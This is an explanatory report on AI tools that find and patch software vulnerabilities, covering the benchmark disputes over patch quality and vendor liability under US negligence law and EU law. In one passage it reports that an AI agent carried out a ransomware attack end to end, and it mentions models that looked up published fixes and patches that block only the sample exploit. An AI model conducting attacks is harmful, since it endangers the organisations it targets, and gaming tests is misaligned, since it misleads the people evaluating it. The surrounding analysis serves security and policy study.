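In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzing service for which it had already used AI to write fuzz targets. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash and the code to CodeMender, and the maintainer can receive a patch with the report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that scanners relying only on AI agents often produce many false positives, and that maintainers are "overwhelmed with AI submissions". It adds that many AI-written patches aren't worth the effort of reviewing them. Fuzzing avoids most of the false positives because it starts from a real crash. To avoid sending bad patches, Google tests each one and has its engineers review them during the trial. It also withholds patches from projects that ban AI-written code.

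### Does AI fix 26% of complex flaws, or 86%?

A public dispute over the quality of AI patches began in August 2026. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that only 26.0% of AI patches for six complex flaws were clean fixes. Trail of Bits replied in September that the benchmark was misleading and that 86% of patches blocked the exploit.

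1Password tested whether AI models could fix six recent flaws that each required changes in several places. It ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each flaw 20 times for every combination of three set-ups and nine prompts, for a total of 6,480 attempts. It excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the software behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

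*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises Trail of Bits' objections. Some prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to test its work, and 1Password did not use the models' highest reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but acknowledged that this figure overstates how many repairs succeeded.

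Suppose the sample exploit for a flawed image library is a picture whose header gives a width of 70,000. A patch that rejects only pictures exactly 70,000 pixels wide would count towards the 86%, even though an attacker could still use a width of 70,001. To count towards the 26%, a patch has to block every known way of exploiting the flaw, add no new vulnerability and leave the library able to open every picture it should.

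Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap when they applied two tests to the same patches for 112 real bugs (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). Patches from the newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. The second test can be too strict, since the researchers saw a correct fix fail because test files clashed.

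Trail of Bits' complaint about misleading prompts is fair, but those prompts explain little of the low score. The models 1Password tested produced clean fixes only 31% of the time with correct guidance, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. The ban on testing and the lower reasoning settings may have mattered more. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited the tools. Trail of Bits also has an interest in the outcome because it is OpenAI's partner in a project that relies on AI to patch open-source software.

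The 26% figure also has no human baseline, as flyingpenguin's fierce blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out. People get complex fixes wrong too. For example, Sean Heelan's first fix for the Linux vulnerability he found was inadequate.

Ordinary flaws are probably easier to fix than the six that 1Password picked. *PatchBench* (2026) contains 213 tasks from 32 projects, with safeguards against models remembering the published fix. The best agent solved 59% of them, Wheeler reports, and 67 were not solved by any agent. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that the best agents correctly fixed about 45 of 63 flaws in early 2026, up from 33 for a 2025 agent. AI can therefore write many of the patches, but someone still has to identify the wrong ones.

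### What attackers do in the meantime

Attackers have started to use AI too. According to Aspen Digital, in May 2026 Google's threat-intelligence staff identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop, and prevented the attack. This is weaker evidence than a record of the attacker using a model, because finished code seldom proves who or what wrote it. Two months later, the security company Sysdig reported what it thought was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds during the attack.

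Exploitation is also fast. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard cited by Aspen Digital, puts the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation at under one day. That average excludes vulnerabilities that are never exploited, which are the majority, and it depends on how the dashboard treats attacks that began before disclosure. But defenders took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32. Even if the first attacks on those flaws came several weeks after disclosure, many organisations would still be exposed.

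Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may also protect less than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents found the exploit before the public patch was available.

The labs can withhold their best models from attackers only until other developers catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, less than the eight months that Lbath and colleagues had found. Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the newest closed models in preliminary cyber tests. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to partners in April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. At the start of November,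 Anthropic still knew of no patch for 4,458 of the flaws it had reported.

### Will defenders run out of old flaws to fix?

After fixing the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, Mozilla declared that "the zero-days are numbered" (quoted in LWN, 2026). The reasoning is that any version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and that each flaw is gone for good once properly fixed. If AI finds flaws much faster than programmers add them, attackers will eventually have few left to exploit.

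curl offers some support for this, since Mythos Preview found so little in code that other tools had already searched. But a search that finds nothing may just have reached its own limits. Months later, OSS Scanner's reports led curl's maintainers to confirm six more vulnerabilities, though all were minor. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found far more than an earlier Claude model had found two versions before.

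The pessimistic view is that new flaws will keep attackers supplied. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a program, and defenders remove a share r of the existing ones each year. Whatever the number at the start, it eventually settles at

100 / r.

If software gains 100 new flaws a year and defenders remove half of the existing ones each year, the total levels off at 200. If they remove 90%, it levels off at about 111. Even if they remove every old flaw, the 100 new ones remain. If developers catch 80 of every 100 new flaws before release, all of these totals fall by four-fifths. In the long run, checking new code before release can therefore reduce flaws more than removing old ones faster. Wheeler warns that AI tends to write insecure code, which could raise the number of new flaws.

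Fixing the source code also does nothing for a device that never receives the update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates and, for instance, run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL has patched it, but some older devices presumably no longer get updates. For those devices, publishing the flaw may only help attackers.

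Both sides are probably right about different software. Browsers have well-paid developers and update automatically, so Mozilla may well find and fix most of the old flaws that attackers could use against Firefox. That is much less likely for a home router running a library that one volunteer maintains.

Better data could show how far each view is correct. To estimate how many flaws remain in a program, researchers could search the same version twice, with different models or methods. If one search finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, with 40 in common, the second search has found 40% of the flaws found by the first. If the searches are independent, the second has also found about 40% of all the flaws, so the program has about 80 / 0.4 = 200, of which 60 are still undiscovered. Similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Repeating the estimate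 for each new version would show whether the total is falling.

Vendors would also have to publish how many users install each fix and how soon. For every flaw that attackers exploit, investigators could record when programmers introduced it and whether a patch already existed. If attacks through old flaws become rare in products whose users install updates quickly, that would support Mozilla's view. If attackers mostly use recent mistakes, or old flaws that already have patches, the pessimists have the better case. The current numbers are consistent with either view. VulnCheck has found attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, which could mean that defenders fixed the rest in time or that attackers had little use for them.

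## What do these tools imply for the care a vendor owes?

A vendor that could have found a flaw with a cheap scan, but never looked, may owe compensation to the people the flaw harmed. In American and English law, this is usually a question of negligence. The person suing has to show that the vendor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care (the level of caution the law requires) and so caused a loss that the law compensates. AI mainly affects the standard of care, because a careful vendor might now run a search that was once too expensive.

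### Barges, radios and scans

Two American cases about boats frame the question. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when

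B < P × L.

Courts treat this more as a guide than as a calculation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on harm done by AI agents, notes that scholars dispute whether it defines negligence.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same logic, a vendor could not excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors don't scan their code either. The comparison has limits, because a radio that gave mostly false storm warnings would have been much less useful, and Sean Heelan got about 50 false reports for each true one in his larger test of o3.

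Custom may also count for more in software than it did in towing. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the accepted practice of their profession, and Musser (2025) argues in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* for treating software developers similarly. On that approach, scanning would become a duty once competent developers regarded it as normal, which could be later than under Hand's formula.

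A hypothetical vendor is deciding whether to scan a product before release. The scan costs $2,000 and produces 50 reports. Checking them at $300 each costs $15,000, and fixing the real flaws costs $8,000, so the total burden, B, is $25,000. If the fixes cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000, and the vendor owes the scan. If the scan instead produces 200 reports and the other figures stay the same, checking them costs $60,000, B rises to $70,000, and the vendor does not owe the scan.

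The price of the scan hardly matters in this example. With 200 reports, B would exceed the benefit even if the scan were free. The break-even point is about 133 reports. Software that tests each report before a person reads it, like XBOW's validators, may therefore do more to create a duty than a cheaper model would. The least certain number is the 0.5 points, which nobody can measure precisely. If the true figure is below 0.25 points, the vendor does not owe even the scan with 50 reports.

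Hand's formula includes the losses of everyone a vendor puts at risk, but the vendor's accountants count only what the vendor will have to pay. If its contracts limit its share to a tenth of the $10 million, the scan is worth $5,000 to the vendor, and it probably won't run it.

### What scans cost

Published costs vary greatly. In August 2025 DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the contest in which a team had earlier found the SQLite crash that interested Google. The finalists' systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a task is much less work than maintaining a product for a year.

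A newer figure comes from Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD, where Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw. According to *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026), an anonymous blog, the whole search cost about $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost under $50. The relevant figure for B is $20,000, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Neither this figure nor DARPA's includes the wages of the people who check reports and release fixes.

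In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram wrote that continuously scanning large codebases with frontier models was too expensive for most open-source projects to do themselves, even without false positives. They were promoting Google's free alternative, but they had no reason to make AI look expensive. A commercial vendor that scans once before each release pays much less.

Finding a flaw also creates work for users. In 2021 researchers discovered a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and Musser notes that one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. A full estimate of B would include such work, although users would have had to do it eventually if attackers had found the flaw first.

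### The case that the standard has risen

AI could lower B in Hand's inequality by making flaws easier to find, and raise P because attackers can search too. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) draws on Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was never well protected, but was left alone because skilled attackers spent their scarce time on valuable targets. If AI removes that scarcity, a vendor of obscure accounting software can no longer assume that nobody will look at its code.

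AI scanning also gives courts a concrete question to ask. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which opposes liability for traditional software, says lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims partly because it is hard to define careful development. It is much easier to argue about whether a $2,000 scan would have found a flaw than about whether the developers were careful in general.

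In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the corporate law firm Skadden, write that people suing after a breach may cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what is "reasonable". They also think that regulators who have been warning about AI attacks are unlikely to accept the novelty of the threat as an excuse. These are predictions, and the document, which is labelled as advertising, cites no ruling that a vendor should have used AI. The lawyers also suggest that patch cycles of weeks "rather than minutes" will probably not satisfy the new expectations. That would be a strange standard, since a vendor that shipped every AI-written patch within minutes would ship many bad ones.

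Careless use of AI could be negligent. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* argues that a company may one day be at fault for not using AI tools, but also for letting them change important systems without enough human oversight. It says who would pay for such a failure is "largely undefined". Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* reported on a related issue, finding that no federal court had yet dealt with a breach that exploited AI-written code.

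### Objections to a higher standard

After a breach, everyone knows which line of code was wrong, and scanning that one file looks cheap. But before release, the vendor had to decide what to scan when the flaw could have been anywhere. The $50 run on OpenBSD shows how misleading hindsight can be. A court also has to judge a vendor by the tools available at the time. Google's AI-written fuzz targets found an OpenSSL flaw in 2024 that had probably been there for two decades, but that is little evidence that anyone was careless in 2010.

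The best tools may also be unavailable. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), so most vendors could not have bought it. Access can be unreliable too. The policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber says in Tews's interview *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (2026) that Anthropic released a slimmed-down version, Fable, on 9 June 2026 and disabled it worldwide three days later because of US export controls. The government reversed its decision after another 18 days.

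This excuse is weaker than it appears. The security company Bishop Fox describes how Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, found the flaw again with commercially available models. He also used them to discover new zero-days in other software. A Lawfare article takes his work as evidence that experts using older models come closer to novices using the newest ones than people had assumed. The new zero-days are better evidence than the OpenBSD flaw, because Provos already knew that flaw existed. His success also depended on expertise that a small vendor would have to hire, which adds to B.

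Volunteers are a harder case. The maintainer of the image library in the first section earns nothing from the phones that run her code, and a duty to scan might persuade her to stop publishing it. It makes more sense to put the duty on the vendor that built her library into a photo app, since that vendor has revenue and chose to use the code. The vendor still needs someone to write and maintain the fix, and if a hundred vendors scan the same library separately, the maintainer may receive a hundred reports of the same flaw.

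Causation may be the biggest obstacle for plaintiffs, who usually have to show that a scan would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In Heelan's smaller test, o3 found a known Linux flaw in 8% of its runs. At that rate, one run would not meet the standard, but nine independent runs just would. Even then, the scan prevents the loss only if someone recognises the report as true and the victim installs the fix in time. If the chance of finding the flaw is 60% and each of the later steps has an 80% chance, the scan would have prevented the loss with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%.

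An expert witness could estimate the first of these numbers by rerunning a model on the old code. The model would have to be from the time and have no access to the published fix. Otherwise it might recall or look up the answer, a problem 1Password also met in its patching test.

### A duty to scan, or to act on what the scan finds?

Sistany argues that law and policy should focus less on finding flaws than on what vendors do with them. His central measure is "release coverage", the share of confirmed flaws that a vendor has fixed by the time it ships a product. The vendor knew about the rest and chose to ship them. He expects these to be worse than average, because developers do the easy fixes first and the harder ones often involve the system's basic design.

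A lawsuit over a known, unfixed flaw is much simpler. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that a scan would have found the flaw, because the vendor's records show that one did. The burden is also smaller, since the vendor has already paid for the scan and the checking. In the example with 200 reports, only the $8,000 of fixes remains, against a benefit of $50,000. Although the vendor had no duty to scan, it probably has a duty to fix what the scan found. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, draws a similar lesson from the tugboat radios, arguing that developers who have safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them.

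If liability depends on what a vendor knows, vendors may avoid looking for flaws. Sistany calls such a duty a "tax on looking" and traces the worry to Eric Rescorla, who asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea at all. Suppose a scan would reveal 100 flaws, the vendor could fix 60 of them before release, and each unfixed flaw that the law covers carries $1,000 in expected liability. If the law covers only known flaws, the vendor's expected liability is $40,000 if it scans and nothing if it doesn't. If the law also covers flaws that a reasonable scan would have found, the vendor's expected liability is still $40,000 if it scans but rises to $100,000 if it doesn't.

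Negligence law covers what a defendant should have known, so in principle it gives vendors a reason to look for flaws. In practice, written records make it easier to prove that a vendor knew about a flaw. If they raise the expected liability for each known flaw to $3,000, the 40 left after a scan cost the vendor $120,000, and not scanning is cheaper again. In this example, liability deters scanning once a known flaw costs the vendor more than two and a half times as much as an unknown one.

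One remedy is to protect vendors that follow good practice. Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes a proposal by Jim Dempsey that would base liability on defects in the product but give a "safe harbor" to vendors with a sound development process. A safe harbour could require vendors to run a scan and work promptly on the serious findings, without requiring them to fix every flaw. A 2015 US law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, though Congress was still debating whether to renew it in August 2026. Swarztrauber told Tews that critics think such protection lets companies "keep sinning" as long as they go to confession. Protecting a vendor's reports while leaving it liable for failing to fix the flaws would answer much of that criticism.

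Another remedy is to let someone else see the records. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities in their systems within three days. The three days can start when an agency's own scan finds the flaw, but the results go automatically to a dashboard that CISA can see, so CISA will notice if an agency stops scanning. Sistany points out that no authority has a similar view of what vendors know. He predicts that vendors would find fewer flaws if their duty depended on what they knew and there was no independent record of it. Under CISA's order, agencies must also review their contracts, which could let them demand coverage figures from vendors without any new law.

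Coverage figures would be easy to manipulate, as Sistany acknowledges. A vendor that fixes 60 of 100 known flaws has 60% coverage. If it narrows the scan to find only 70 flaws, including the same 60, its coverage rises to 86%, but the product is just as vulnerable. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish the scope of the scan with the result.

### United States law

American vendors seldom have to argue about the standard of care, because two other rules stop most claims first. One is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing in negligence for purely financial harm. Musser lists software cases that courts have allowed to proceed, and all of them concerned physical danger or injury. They involved a heart monitor, a truck that stalled in an intersection and a baby monitor. The typical costs of a cyberattack, such as lost business and data recovery, are financial,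 so the rule generally bars negligence claims for them. States apply the rule differently, however. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a court reviewed the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not automatically bar the claims.

The other obstacle is the contract, since software licences commonly disclaim warranties and limit liability. Musser finds that courts routinely enforce these terms even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. Customers with enough bargaining power can demand better terms, and Simon and colleagues expect contracts to include more promises about AI security tools. Hyperdimensional defends the general arrangement, arguing that freedom from such lawsuits has helped software drive American growth.

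The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that fail to take reasonable security measures, which it treats as an unfair or deceptive practice. Musser notes that its authority here remains in doubt and that its actions do not compensate victims. California lets consumers claim $100 to $750 each if a business's poor security exposes their unencrypted personal information. A breach affecting a million people could therefore cost $100 million to $750 million, but the claims are against the business that held the data, and that business often did not write the software.

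Congress has not adopted proposals for broader liability. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed making companies that assemble finished products liable for attacks through "known and unpatched" vulnerabilities. This is close to a duty to act on findings. The White House's 2023 strategy proposed going further, but *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Standalone)* observes that three years later Congress had enacted no such law. The essay also records an objection from BSA, a software industry association, that liability would distract companies from "higher-value activities".

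The current administration has focused on coordination. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patch distribution, and a voluntary scheme for testing new models. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July under the Treasury Department. In describing the order, Simon and colleagues mention no new liability for vendors.

Musser supports more liability but thinks most proposals set the wrong limits on it. A rule limited to vulnerabilities would not cover the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024, because no attacker was involved. He warns that such a rule would also encourage vendors to rush out buggy patches for low-risk vulnerabilities. AI makes that concern more serious because it can find vulnerabilities and write hasty patches in large numbers. Musser would make developers liable for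 all kinds of bugs but let only people in a close contractual relationship with them sue.

### European Union law

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The requirement covers products already on the market, but it does not apply to a flaw that only the vendor's own scan has found.

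The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test their security regularly and effectively, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties don't apply to products already on the market by that date unless the manufacturer later modifies the products substantially.

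Sistany claims that no rule for vendors depends on what they know internally. He is right about reporting, but the main duties will depend on it. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell its maintainer and fix the problem. One that knows, or has reason to believe, that its product breaks the security requirements will have to correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it. Regulators can demand the relevant documents, but Sistany's point about visibility still applies because the vendor writes them.

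The testing duty means a vendor can't lawfully stay unaware of vulnerabilities by never looking for them. The Act doesn't say that tests must use AI, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that a test is "effective" if it misses flaws that a cheap, widely available model finds.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. They can't exclude this liability by contract, and an attacker's involvement does not reduce it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but only for individuals, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The vendor may therefore have to pay if an attacker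 exploits the photo app to erase someone's family pictures, but the directive doesn't cover the loss of a florist's customer records.

The volunteer who wrote the image library is exempt if she supplied it outside commercial activity, but the vendor that included the library in its product is liable for a defect in it. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its scan reports. If the vendor fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut that presumption.

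AI scanning matters most to the defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which suggests that a vendor who can still update its app has to keep up with better scanners after the sale. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

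It is unclear whether a restricted tool like Mythos Preview counts as part of the state of knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. A vendor outside Project Glasswing could argue that the model was not accessible to it, and the person suing could reply that ordinary models would have found the same flaw.

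The defence also puts the burden of proof on the vendor. Suppose an expert runs a model that was publicly available at the time and finds the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff would still have to show that a reasonable vendor would have run the model often enough to find the flaw. Under the directive, the vendor has to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw, and eight successes make that very difficult.
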